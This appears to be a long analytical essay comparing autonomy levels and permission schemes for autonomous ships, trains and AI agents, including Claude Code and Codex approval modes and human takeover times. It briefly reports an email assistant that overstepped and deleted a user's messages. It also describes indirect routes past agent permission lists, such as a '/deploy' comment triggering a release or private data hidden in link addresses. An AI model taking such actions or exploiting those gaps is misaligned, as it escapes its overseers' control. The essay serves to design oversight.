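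Some of the code's rules resemble permissions more than its general descriptions do, as is also true of the British rail regulator's guidance on unattended trains. Navigation software may draft a voyage plan, but it shouldn't be able to use or modify a plan until the master has checked that it is correct and approved it. The software then follows the route within set limits on deviation, and alerts the master if circumstances call for a departure from the plan. The collision-avoidance provisions require timely action and have no approval step, presumably because waiting for approval could cause a collision.

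This pattern is useful for AI agents because it reduces the number of approvals without eliminating them. Suppose a company wants an agent to move its customer records to a new system. Someone could approve the plan, let the agent carry out the planned steps, and require it to ask before doing anything outside the plan. Approving each of several thousand steps would be slower and probably less careful.

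The comparison has limits. Instruments can measure how far a ship is from its route, but whether an agent has deviated from "move the customer records" may depend on how someone reads the plan. If the agent deletes duplicates along the way, one manager might consider that part of the job and another might not. A plan for an agent therefore has to name the permitted actions, not just the goal.

Collision avoidance is also a poor model for most office work, because ships sometimes have to act before anyone can answer, while an agent can usually wait an hour to send an email. A company should be sceptical of an exception for urgent actions unless waiting would do real damage, as it might when an agent is blocking an intruder from a network.

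### The task allocation summary

The modes table shows who does what in each phase of a voyage. A second document, the task allocation summary, describes how people and systems share functions and tasks in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. It should emphasize the control actions expected of each, and give enough detail for someone to evaluate the human operators' workload and the support they have for thinking and deciding.

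Governments should also take the summary into account when they decide how many people a ship needs, on board or at a remote operations centre. It also helps determine what extra training the crew receives. Staffing is therefore decided as part of the same process as what a system may do.

This is one of the more valuable ideas in the code for anyone setting an AI agent's permissions, because approval rules that are each sensible can together create more work than one person can do. Suppose an agent needs approval six times an hour. One person can handle that comfortably, but if the same person supervises 20 such agents, a request arrives every 30 seconds and each decision is likely to be careless. No single row of a permissions table would reveal the problem, since every row could correctly list a person as the approver.

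Distinguishing normal from abnormal situations is helpful too. A company might let an agent restart a server on an ordinary day but not during a security incident, when a restart could destroy evidence. If the permission isn't limited to normal situations, it allows the restart in both cases.

### The dispute over levels

The code avoids a scale, but the debate about whether ships should have one predates it. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) argue that autonomy is either present or absent, so it has no levels. They say it varies in which functions it covers and under what conditions people can rely on it.

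The main example is an autopilot. It is autonomous in open water with nothing ahead, because the operator knows there is nothing to hit for some time and can safely do something else. Among obstacles it is only automatic, because the operator has to keep checking whether the course is still safe. If it is connected to a radar that gives enough warning of danger, it is autonomous again. The autopilot does the same thing in all three cases, but its classification depends on whether a person can safely stop paying attention.

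On this account, where the people are affects only how quickly they can respond and isn't part of autonomy, so a scale that includes it, as the IMO's did, mixes up two different things.

Rødseth and Wennersberg are also sceptical about the highest level of most autonomy scales. An owner will want to give a ship new instructions during a voyage and keep some control over a valuable asset. Parts will eventually fail, and recovery will probably need people. Once an operator is available, leaving the hardest situations to that person is usually cheaper than automating them. They acknowledge that a fully autonomous ship might be simpler in one way, since it would avoid the difficulties of sharing work with people, but proving that it could cope with everything would be very hard. If they are right, few ships will ever belong in the "fully autonomous" category.

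I think the weakest part of their argument is the claim that autonomy is simply there or not.

Even if a system can only pass or fail the test, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. It is also hard to distinguish "automatic" from "autonomous". When IACS reviewed ship terminology proposed by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2021, it found no clear definition of the difference. Rødseth and Wennersberg rely on definitions that ISO published the following year.

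Rødseth and Wennersberg also end up with something like a short scale, running from more human attention to less. In one mode, the operator must be able to intervene immediately. In another, the system can control the ship but the operator has to keep an eye on it, with brief absences at the operator's discretion. In a third, the system is in control and will alert the operator in time. Rødseth and Wennersberg accept that many existing levels draw similar distinctions. They improve on those levels by attaching the mode to a particular function under particular conditions, so that it can change as soon as the conditions do.

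### What levels are good for

The best argument for levels is that they give people a common language. The IMO had to review a large body of rules before anyone had agreed on a list of autonomous functions, and using four categories made the work manageable. Describing a ship's autonomy in full takes far more effort. A ship with ten functions, four voyage phases and three modes could need 120 rows in the code's table. According to the IMO report, some delegations on the committee suggested that the proposed records might need simplifying for practical use.

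The same report also notes that many developing countries have limited technical capacity to oversee autonomous ships. An inspector can check a number quickly but needs specialist knowledge to judge a long table, although the number helps only if it describes the right thing.

Levels can also provide a simple legal trigger, as in California, where the rules for autonomous vehicles begin at Level 3. Under the MASS Code's more complicated test, a ship counts as a MASS only if its technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform, and the government responsible for the ship judges that complying with other rules would be impracticable or insufficient. This makes it harder for an owner to escape the rules by choosing a convenient label, but two governments could reach different conclusions about identical ships.

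Some classification societies use levels for another purpose, to set technical requirements according to how much a system does. According to Rødseth and Wennersberg, Lloyd's Register proposed seven levels in 2017, from AL0 to AL6, and DNV defined five in 2021. Both sets describe the relationship between the operator and the automation, from support for human decisions to automatic control without an operator's intervention. DNV's levels apply to navigation functions, so they avoid the main fault of the IMO's degrees, which gave one label to a whole ship. A scale can be quite informative when it covers one kind of function, so a short one might also work for an AI agent that writes and releases software.

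### Which argument fits AI agents

A scale for AI agents could easily repeat the IMO's mistake. Suppose a company defines its levels so that a level 1 agent makes suggestions, a level 2 agent acts while its user watches, a level 3 agent acts in the background with a support team on call, and a level 4 agent acts independently. The agent may do exactly the same things at level 3 as at level 2, but with a support team on call instead of a user watching. Someone who approved the move to level 3 because "the agent has proved itself" might not notice that they had approved weaker supervision.

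The case against levels is convincing for a single action. An agent either may or may not send a refund of up to $50 without asking. Permission can't be partial, so even a company that is 90% confident in the agent has to choose a function, state the conditions and decide whether to allow it. If the company later raises the limit to $100, it changes the conditions, and calling the agent "more autonomous" adds no information.

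However, the autopilot argument depends on a warning arriving in time. A radar has a known range, and engineers can test whether it detects other ships. An AI agent may not recognise that it has reached the limit of what it should do. Emily's email assistant, for example, gave no sign of noticing that it had overstepped. An agent's permission should therefore depend on conditions that separate software can check, such as the size of a payment or whether the recipient is on an approved list, which are much stronger safeguards than the agent's own confidence.

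The yes-or-no view also fits review after the fact poorly. If a manager checks one refund in ten at the end of the day, the agent issues every refund alone but still needs human attention. Rødseth and Wennersberg treat an operator who can veto a proposed action as being in control, which is reasonable for someone watching a ship. But if an AI agent's payment goes ahead in ten minutes unless somebody objects, it might go ahead because nobody was looking. The MASS Code handles these cases better by recording who performs a function separately from who supervises it.

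Levels may still be useful outside the company, for instance when a buyer wants a rough idea of what a product does before reading the details. A law also needs some way to decide which agents it covers, but it could do this without levels by covering any agent that can move money or delete customer records without a person's approval. That rule is about as easy to state as "level 3 and above", and a company couldn't avoid it by giving its agent a lower number.

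## How AI agents are graded and given permissions today

Since 2025, researchers have published several scales for grading AI agents, and the companies that make agents have added settings that control when an agent must ask for approval. The scales usually grade a whole agent, whereas the settings apply to particular actions, such as editing a file or connecting to a website. An agent's settings are therefore usually a better guide than its grade to what it may do without approval.

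### What the scales measure

One way to grade an agent is by what its user still has to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role and illustrate them with a single request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

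- Operator (Level 1): the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports on request.
- Collaborator (Level 2): the agent drafts a plan, which the user can edit. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Consultant (Level 3): the agent leads and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
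- Approver (Level 4): the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
- Observer (Level 5): the user can read a log of what the agent does and switch it off in an emergency.

The model, tools and computer are the same at all five levels, so the example supports the paper's main claim that autonomy is the developer's choice and doesn't follow automatically from capability. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent that can earn money alone poses similar risks to one that needs a single click of approval to do so.

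The ladder works less well when approvals are frequent. A user who must approve every mouse click counts as an "approver" but is much more involved than Level 4 suggests. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent that needs approval for every click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They tentatively answer that it depends on which actions need approval. That is sensible, and it means the user's role alone can't determine the grade.

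Cihon and colleagues assess an agent by reading its code, which is cheaper than running it and can't cause an accident. They score five attributes separately: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how freely it coordinates its steps, when it consults people and how well people can monitor it. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents. Eight received the highest score for actions, which goes to agents that can run code, because code can do almost anything a computer can. One of the eight, GPT-Academic, also had the highest scores for environment and coordination, but it always consulted its user. Averaging its scores would have put it somewhere in the middle and hidden both the high scores and the constant consultation.

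The researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For actions, they scored only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools to those AutoGen provides. If three specialists with the source code disagree this much about what an agent can do, a company choosing a product from its description is unlikely to judge it better.

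An agent's code can also give a wrong impression of when it consults people. An AutoGen agent set to ask after every step may still continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. Feng and colleagues object more generally that code doesn't capture how users and agents interact. They would test an agent with a person on standby, starting with no help and adding more until the agent succeeds often enough, then grade it by the least involvement it needed. This would measure interaction, but the grade would again depend partly on capability. A weak agent that never asks for help and a strong agent designed to wait for approval would both fail the first round.

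Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels of driving automation to AI agents. An A.1 system automates a single task. An A.2 system automates a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take control. An A.3 system does most tasks but needs a person's input for critical decisions. An A.4 system can do all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system needs no oversight. For a car, "all tasks" means the tasks of driving, which engineers had already defined. A general-purpose agent has no such defined set of tasks, so it's hard to say whether it does most of them or all of them.

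The same paper gives A.3 to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, when it has tools such as a web browser. Few companies would give these two systems the same permissions. The paper's other three measures help separate them. AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy because it can affect only a game, while Claude with tools scores 3. Claude also scores higher for the complexity of its goals and the variety of its work. Four measures are better than one, but they all describe the whole system, so a manager couldn't tell from them whether Claude may send an email without asking.

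The risk framework by Liu and colleagues uses the five user roles as one input to an agent's overall risk tier. Autonomy levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high, but a single high score on another risk item is still enough to put an agent in the top tier. The framework's worked example puts a tool that only advises a doctor or banker in Tier 3, the highest, because it may read regulated data, even though its autonomy level is 1 or 2. An agent that makes payments is in Tier 2, despite its higher autonomy level of 3.

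The payments example looks like a mistake, even though tiers and autonomy levels can reasonably differ. The agent scores 1 for authority to act, which the framework's rubric reserves for agents that can only read or advise. Full authority to carry out transactions scores 3, which would put the agent in Tier 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. A company that relied on the example could end up with weaker controls on an agent that spends money than on one that only gives advice.

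### Permission settings in two coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, has six permission modes. The table below simplifies the list in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common commands such as moving or copying them |
| Plan | Reading files, and commands that a second AI model approves |
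| Auto | Everything, subject to checks by the second model |
| Don't ask | Only what someone has approved in advance, with everything else refused |
| Bypass permissions | Everything, with a few exceptions |

These modes don't run in order from least to most autonomous. "Don't ask" never waits for a person, so it is close to Level 5 if the grade depends on the user's role. But a company could use it for an agent that is only allowed to read files and run one set of tests. In Manual mode, the agent constantly needs its user's approval, but the user can approve almost anything.

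When Anthropic announced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user for approval before every file edit and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By late November, Anthropic had made auto mode, in which a second model reviews most actions, the starting mode for anyone using the current version in a terminal or VS Code. Sessions still start in Manual mode when a script launches them or when an organisation uses Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law.

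Auto mode first checks each action against any rules the user or company has written to allow actions, bar them or require approval. It then lets Claude Code read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, with some exceptions. Nearly everything else goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks releasing software to users, deleting cloud data in bulk, merging code that no person has approved and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

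A user can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but only with specific instructions. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough to let the agent overwrite a project's shared history. The user must also name the branch, or line of work, to be overwritten. The approval normally covers one action. This is a useful model for other agents because it prevents a casual remark from becoming a general permission.

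A user can also set a limit by typing something like "don't push". The classifier enforces it by rereading the conversation, so the limit can disappear if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule for users who need a guarantee. It also warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive work.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, separates two kinds of control that Claude Code's modes combine. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, and an approval policy, which determines when it must ask. In the usual setup, Codex can read and edit files and run commands in the project folder, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. A company can also combine a read-only sandbox with a policy of never asking, so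 that the agent works entirely alone but can't change anything.

The sandbox limits an agent's capability, and the approval policy limits its authority. A read-only sandbox would have stopped Emily's email assistant from deleting her messages even if it misunderstood her.

OpenAI also lets a second agent answer approval requests. This reviewer refuses the most dangerous actions, allows high-risk ones only with enough authorisation from the user, and can approve the rest. If the review fails, the action doesn't run. Actions inside the sandbox get no extra review, so where a company sets the sandbox's boundary largely determines which actions are reviewed. A feature called Computer Use lets Codex operate other programs through their windows and buttons, but requests for access to each program still go to the user. For its own staff, OpenAI rules out the unrestricted sandbox mode and requires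 approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar web domain.

### One agent on four scales

Suppose a developer runs Claude Code on an ordinary computer with internet access. The four scales don't grade this version, so the table below applies their published definitions to it.

| Scale | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Unclear: the user approves each step, as at Level 1, but the agent does the planning, as at Level 3 or 4 | Level 4 |
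| Adapted driving levels (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | A.2 | A.3 |
| Code inspection: consulting people (Cihon and colleagues) | Lowest | Roughly middle |
| Code inspection: actions (Cihon and colleagues) | Highest | Highest |
| Risk tier (Liu and colleagues) | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

The change of mode raises the adapted driving level and the score for working without consulting people. The score for actions stays the same because the agent can run code in both modes. The risk tier also stays the same, since an agent that can reach outside systems is already in the top tier. A company using the risk tier alone would have no reason to reassess the agent when its developers stopped approving each action.

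If the developer leaves the agent in auto mode and connects it to a live customer database, none of the grades in the table would change, even though the agent could now erase a company's records rather than just damage a hobby project. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's separate efficacy score might rise, and some of the items behind the risk tier would rise too.

Most agent scales start with a description of the whole agent, not a list of functions like the one behind the rail grades. Claude Code's modes are closer to the rail approach, because each one stands for a list of actions the agent can take without asking. But Anthropic keeps changing the list behind auto mode. For example, version 2.1.257 began blocking attempts to read certain credentials of the computer the agent runs on. A company that approves auto mode would therefore need to record the version number, because what the mode allows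 depends on it.

### What government frameworks add

Governments have begun to include autonomy in their definitions, but the main frameworks these researchers cite don't provide a scale for setting permissions. As Cihon and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act refers to systems with "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Act's duties depend mainly on which of four risk tiers a system belongs to. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to suit their risks, level of autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't define levels of autonomy.

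In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined a fully autonomous system in 2005 as one expected to complete its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention". Including scope is useful because it ties autonomy to a stated job. NIST's later framework for managing AI risk is voluntary and covers how organisations should map, measure, manage and govern those risks. Liu and colleagues note that the Federal Reserve's guidance on the models banks use explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, so banks can't use it to set their agents' permissions.

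Risk tiers are a reasonable basis for law because a legislature can require more testing, documentation or supervision for dangerous uses, even though it can't foresee the invoices and databases that each company's agents will handle.

### The case for grading each function

Agents can be good at one task and poor at another that looks closely related. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research and where their performance remains uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, and at 25% of tasks that involve writing the code that runs finished models for users.

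A single grade for both monitoring and code would be misleading. A grade based on the monitoring would suggest too much trust in the code, while one based on the code might lead engineers to spend nights watching training runs that an agent could have watched. A rail-style table with a row for each function avoids this, and the case for it is stronger for agents than for trains because agents' functions differ so much.

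Agents are also less likely to complete longer tasks. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A company might therefore let an agent fix small faults alone but require approval of its plan for anything that would take a person most of a day.

These rates also change quickly. In March, the estimates had been 23% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. A company that set its agent's permissions then would have had good reason to review them by October, whereas a railway can keep the same division of work for decades.

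When deciding what an agent may do, a company has to consider how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would notice it, as well as how often the agent succeeds. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) restates the agents' 25% success rate on coding tasks as a 75% failure rate. That may be acceptable if the agent writes code in a separate copy and automatic tests reject most of the failures, because a bad attempt does little harm. Success at 79% of monitoring tasks might not be good enough if a missed fault wastes a week of computing.

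"Monitoring training runs" is also too broad for a single row, because it could mean watching the metrics, alerting an engineer or stopping the run. Stopping a healthy run by mistake is much worse than sending an unnecessary alert, so a company might let an agent watch runs and send alerts on its own but require approval before it stops one.

### Whether a list of tools can replace a list of functions

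The main objection to function-by-function grading is that nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do, and a company that could write down every step might not need an agent. Some researchers make this open-endedness part of the definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote a 2023 paper that describes agentic systems as pursuing goals "without their behavior having been specified in advance".

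One reply is that a company can instead list the agent's tools and access rights, which are finite even if its possible plans are not. The company knows which folders the agent can change, which websites it can contact and whose accounts it can use, because someone had to set up that access.

This works well for setting outer limits. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, for instance, it can use stored passwords and keys only while it sets up its workspace. OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work, so the agent can't leak them, however it combines its tools. Turning off the network has a similar effect, as long as the sandbox works. Such limits are more dependable than a rule such as "don't share anything confidential" because they don't require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour.

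A list of tools is less useful for deciding what needs approval within those limits, especially when a tool has many uses. A tool that refunds up to $50 to the customer's original card has only one use, so its entry on the list is practically a function. A tool that runs any command on a computer is also one entry, but it covers deleting files, sending data and installing software.

When a user switches Anthropic's Claude Code to auto mode, it suspends rules that allow every command or any Python code. These rules look like permissions for tools, but they allow almost anything. A rule that allows one named test command stays in force.

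Narrow tools can still combine in ways nobody listed. An agent with ten tools can make six calls in a million different sequences (10⁶), not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Most of those sequences are harmless or useless, but no one could check them all. Testing has the same limit. Lassiter and Bent describe a benchmark that compares an agent's tool calls with the calls its designers expected. This can show whether the agent picks the right tool for a known task, but it can't reveal a dangerous combination that no one thought to include.

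A company can look at what combinations of actions could achieve instead of examining every sequence. To prevent leaks, it could list the places where the agent can read private data and the ways it can send data out. Five places and four ways out would make 20 pairs, which the company could review in an afternoon. It might let the agent read customer records and post on a public website, but require approval for any post made after reading the records.

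Anthropic's list of blocked actions includes several harder cases, in which other systems react to what the agent does. On some software projects, a "/deploy" comment makes an automated program release the software, so an agent that may only write comments can trigger a release. An agent that may edit files and save them to a shared project can change the project's build instructions so that another computer sends out a password. It can also put private data into the address of a link, which passes the data on when someone opens it. In these cases, the list of tools covers all of the agent's own tools but may leave out the programs that respond to them.

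Anthropic has blocked these routes because someone recognised them, and it added the rule about links later than most of the others. More such routes probably exist. A reviewing model can help because it judges each action and doesn't need an exact match on a list. However, Claude Code normally leaves file contents and web pages out of its classifier's input so that hostile text in them can't influence it directly. This is a sensible precaution, but the classifier may have to judge whether an outgoing message is private without access to the source of its contents.

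The usefulness of a list of permitted tools therefore depends on the agent. For a customer-service agent that can look up an order, issue a small refund and send one of ten standard replies, the list comes close to the rail table, and a company could set a permission for each tool. For a coding agent with a command line and a browser, the list can limit the damage, but the company also needs separate rules for specific consequences, such as spending money, publishing something or deleting data it can't restore. Those rules should apply whichever tool the agent uses. For example, if releasing software requires approval, the agent should need approval even when it triggers the release by posting a comment.

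## Whether a person can notice a problem and take over in time

A rule that requires approval before an agent releases software protects a company only if the approver can recognise a bad release. Grades and permission tables record that someone is supposed to supervise, but they don't show whether that person can do so in practice, which a company can test.

### The takeover-time condition

A supervisor can prevent harm only if:

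**time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm can no longer be prevented**

The time until harm and the total time a person takes to notice, understand and stop a problem are both counted from when the problem begins. Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong files and will reach the only copy of a company's accounts in 60 seconds. Its user notices after 30 seconds, takes 20 to work out what is happening and 5 to stop it. The total is 55 seconds, so the accounts are saved. If the user had been reading something else and noticed after 40 seconds, the total would be 65 and the accounts would be deleted.

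The deadline for taking over can come well before the harm. A train driver who brakes one second before a collision has acted too late to prevent it.

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, propose a similar condition for ships. They define the maximum response time as the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe. The operator may leave the controls only if the response deadline is longer than the maximum response time.

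Comparing the slowest response with the tightest deadline is stricter than comparing averages. An operator who usually responds in 30 seconds can still miss a deadline that averages two minutes, because some responses take three minutes and some deadlines are shorter than two.

Rødseth and colleagues suggest rough response times of one minute for crew who are awake but busy and 20 minutes for crew who are asleep. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers five nautical miles in 20 minutes. If another ship approaches head-on at the same speed, the automation has to detect it more than ten nautical miles away to wake the crew in time. Rødseth and Wennersberg think this may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar.

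Their response time starts with an alert, so the operator needs almost no time to notice the problem. This works only for problems the automation can detect. An AI agent may not detect its own mistake, as with Emily's email assistant, so its supervisor often has to notice it.

Estimates differ on how quickly an operator can respond, even with an alert. Rødseth and Wennersberg think an operator in a remote centre could very likely take over a ship in less than a minute, and they cite car experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, thinks seconds are plausible for an officer already following events on the bridge, but minutes are more likely for a remote operator who has been busy with another ship. Both papers discuss an operator responsible for up to six ships, and neither measured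 the response time. If a designer allows one minute and the operator needs three, the ship will fail the condition even if its paperwork names a supervisor.

### Drivers who mostly watch

Railways have studied this kind of supervision in more detail, especially at GoA2, where the driver mostly watches. *Automation in Railway* (Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich, 2024) describes eye-tracking research on drivers using the European train control system, which shows instructions on a screen in the cab. The drivers watched the screen continuously and only glanced at the track. At GoA2, they would still be responsible for spotting obstacles on the track.

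Automatic driving also seems to slow drivers' reactions. *Effects of Expertise for Automatic Train Operations* (Brandenburger and Jipp, 2017) tested 26 train drivers in a realistic simulator, with manual and automatic speed control. The drivers took longer to react to unexpected events when the system controlled the speed. More experienced drivers were better at matching their reliance on the automation to its reliability, but the resulting difference in performance was only a trend.

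No single reaction time would be enough to set a deadline. Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Train Drivers' Performance to Inform the Development of Automatic Train Operation*, tested 43 people in a simulated cab and found that reaction times to objects on the track depended on the object's size, its contrast with the background and the train's speed. The equivalent for an agent would be to test its supervisor on obvious errors, such as a payment of $1 million instead of $100, and on subtle ones, such as a payment of the right amount to the wrong account.

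Fatigue makes monitoring harder. In *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation*, Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp (2019) had 32 professional drivers work for two simulated hours at different grades of automation. Those at an intermediate grade reported more fatigue than those at a high grade, who monitored automated trains from a control centre and drove them remotely when something went wrong. The control-centre drivers had a higher workload but were less sleepy.

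*Remote Control of Automation* (Brandenburger, 2021), a dissertation based on several laboratory studies with professional drivers, found a similar pattern in performance. Drivers handled failures worse at intermediate grades as the work became more monotonous, and the less monotonous remote job improved their performance. ERA (2022) was more cautious about these results, describing reactions at the higher grades as only "supposedly quicker".

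If the finding holds, supervision may work worst at middle levels of automation rather than at the highest, because there the system does nearly everything and a person has to watch it continuously. A company might choose this arrangement as a cautious first step with an AI agent, letting it work while an employee watches. Giving the employee decisions to make would be safer.

Much of the evidence comes from simulators at the German Aerospace Center, whose researchers also designed a prototype workplace for remote train operators. In *From GoA2 to Remote Operation*, Naumann and Brandenburger argue that the problems of GoA2 may favour moving to GoA3 with such an operator. The results may still be correct, but a replication by researchers without a design of their own would be valuable.

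Results from smaller studies are less clear. In *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues (2025) had 14 drivers complete three automatic journeys, with a 55-minute memory task during the second to tire them. On the third journey, the drivers reacted more slowly to objects and missed more reminders to press the safety device that confirms a driver is alert. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few drivers, the study could easily have missed a real effect on reactions. Only heart rate variability changed significantly, and it fell, although the researchers had predicted that fatigue would raise it.

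*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks on a Swedish line and predicts that GoA2 will expose drivers to more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. It also reports a Dutch simulation in which automatic driving increased traffic controllers' workload because information from the trains didn't fit the controllers' existing systems and procedures. A study of the driver alone would have missed this. Similarly, an agent that writes code faster may save its user time but give more work to whoever reviews the code.

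Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich recommend that GoA2 drivers alternate between monitoring and driving manually. An accountant who supervises an invoicing agent could similarly process some invoices by hand. This would take time, but someone who hasn't done a job for a year may struggle to recognise when it is going wrong.

### The first seconds of a takeover

Even in a better job, a remote operator has to understand an alert. Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues (2026) tested this online in *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation* with 160 people, including 28 train drivers. Each participant received eight requests to take over a train. After each request, they watched a ten-second video of the operator's screens and had to find the reason for the request within the first five seconds. The reason might be in the camera view, the train's data or a notification window.

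On average, participants found 5.3 of the eight reasons. They had received an alert every time, so they didn't have to notice the problem themselves, but about a third of the time they didn't work out what it was.

Half the requests came while participants were doing a visual search task, which reduced their odds of finding the reason by about a third. Alerts that directed attention to the critical part of the screen roughly doubled the odds compared with a simple warning tone. Someone with an even chance of finding the reason would instead have about a 40% chance with the extra task, or 69% with a guided alert.

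Participants unexpectedly did slightly better on general questions about the train's situation when they had the extra task, perhaps because it kept them alert. But they were worse at finding the one thing that mattered. A supervisor who can describe what an agent is doing may therefore still miss the reason to stop it.

Train drivers did no better than the others at finding the reasons, although 28 drivers may be too few to reveal a modest advantage, and the screens were new to everyone. Five seconds is also very little time. In the remote workplace that Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich describe, the train has already stopped when the operator receives a request for help, so the operator has much longer to understand the problem.

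For AI agents, the guided alerts are probably the most useful part of the study. A prompt such as "The agent wants to send an email. Allow?" is close to a simple warning tone, while "This email goes to someone outside the company and has a salary spreadsheet attached" shows the approver where to look. But software can only point out a danger that someone has taught it to recognise.

### A collision a supervising driver couldn't prevent

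On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of another near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the driver of the moving train. Her train was running automatically while she supervised from the front cab, much as a driver does at GoA2.

In its 2010 report, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, attributed the collision to an electrical circuit in the track that failed to detect a stopped train. The railway used these circuits to locate trains, so the control system treated the track as empty and signaled the following train to keep going. Its driver applied the emergency brake but couldn't stop in time.

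She received no warning because the automatic system that should have given one had failed to detect the stopped train. However closely she paid attention, she could notice the danger only when the train came into view, and by then she had too little time left.

After a similar fault near Rosslyn station in 2005, drivers saw the trains ahead and stopped before hitting them. The railway then developed a better test for its circuits, but the investigators found that it hadn't made sure its staff used the test. The drivers' success showed only that they had enough time on that occasion, though it could easily have suggested that they were a reliable backup.

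An AI agent's supervisor can be in the same position. If an agent pays an invoice using incorrect bank details from a database, and the approval screen uses the same database, the approver will see two matching account numbers. To catch the error, the approver needs an independent source, such as the supplier's original contract.

### What the ship code asks of supervisors

Under the IMO's MASS Code, crew and remote operators responsible for a ship have a general duty to be ready to take over. They should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions without putting the task at risk, and should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation and assume responsibility.

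The two provisions depend on each other. It would be unreasonable to require an operator to be ready at all times while allowing a design that gives ten seconds' notice. The code doesn't specify how much time is "ample", so the ship's owner and its government have to decide. It does require remote operators to take part in realistic tests of the systems before certification, so the owner can measure how long operators need.

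The rules on navigation software are more specific and say that an operator must be able to override it from any location that can control navigation. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. The provisions on remote operation add that only one location should have control at a time, and that everyone should be able to see which one.

The idea of an independent override applies directly to AI agents. Typing "stop" into a chat is a weak override if the agent has to read the message and act on it. A button that ends the agent's process or revokes its passwords will work even if the agent misunderstands the situation. The company should also check what the button leaves running, because the agent may already have started a job on another computer.

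Taking over from an agent requires more than stopping it. Someone who interrupts a transfer of customer records has to know which records have moved and how to finish or reverse the job. Porathe doubts that remote operators who have lost their ship-handling skills could steer entirely by hand, and suggests letting them set a heading and speed instead. An agent's supervisor might likewise need a prepared "undo the last batch" command more than full access to the database.

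Porathe's example of a missing override is the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, which lost all power in a storm off Norway in March 2019 with 1,373 people on board. Early that morning, the generators had set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds after the engine crew acknowledged it. In the afternoon, the generators shut down, and the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground before the crew restored power. According to Porathe's reconstruction, which relies on an interim investigation and press reports, the shutdown was automatic and protected the engines but endangered the ship. He argues that the crew should have been able to postpone it.

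After 18 alarms that cleared by themselves, it would be natural to treat the next one as routine. People who review an AI agent's approval requests can develop the same habit.

### One person supervising several ships or agents

Under the MASS Code, a remote operations centre that runs more than one ship needs a separate staffing document for each ship and a plan for watchkeeping and other tasks across all of them. Every government that issued one of the documents has to approve the plan. Without it, the same qualified operator could be listed in the staffing documents of six ships at once.

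Screens that show alerts for several ships should group them by ship and let an operator pass some ships' alerts to a colleague. Where practical, each situation should produce only one alert. If something abnormal affects more than one ship, the code treats it as an alarm. Adding a ship to a centre may require a review of the original approval.

These provisions set no maximum number of ships per operator. The figure of six comes from a research project and was based on open water with little traffic. Porathe expects an operator to handle fewer ships in busy areas and probably only one while mooring. He suggests scheduling operators at different levels of readiness during a shift, so that the automation can take into account how quickly an operator is likely to respond.

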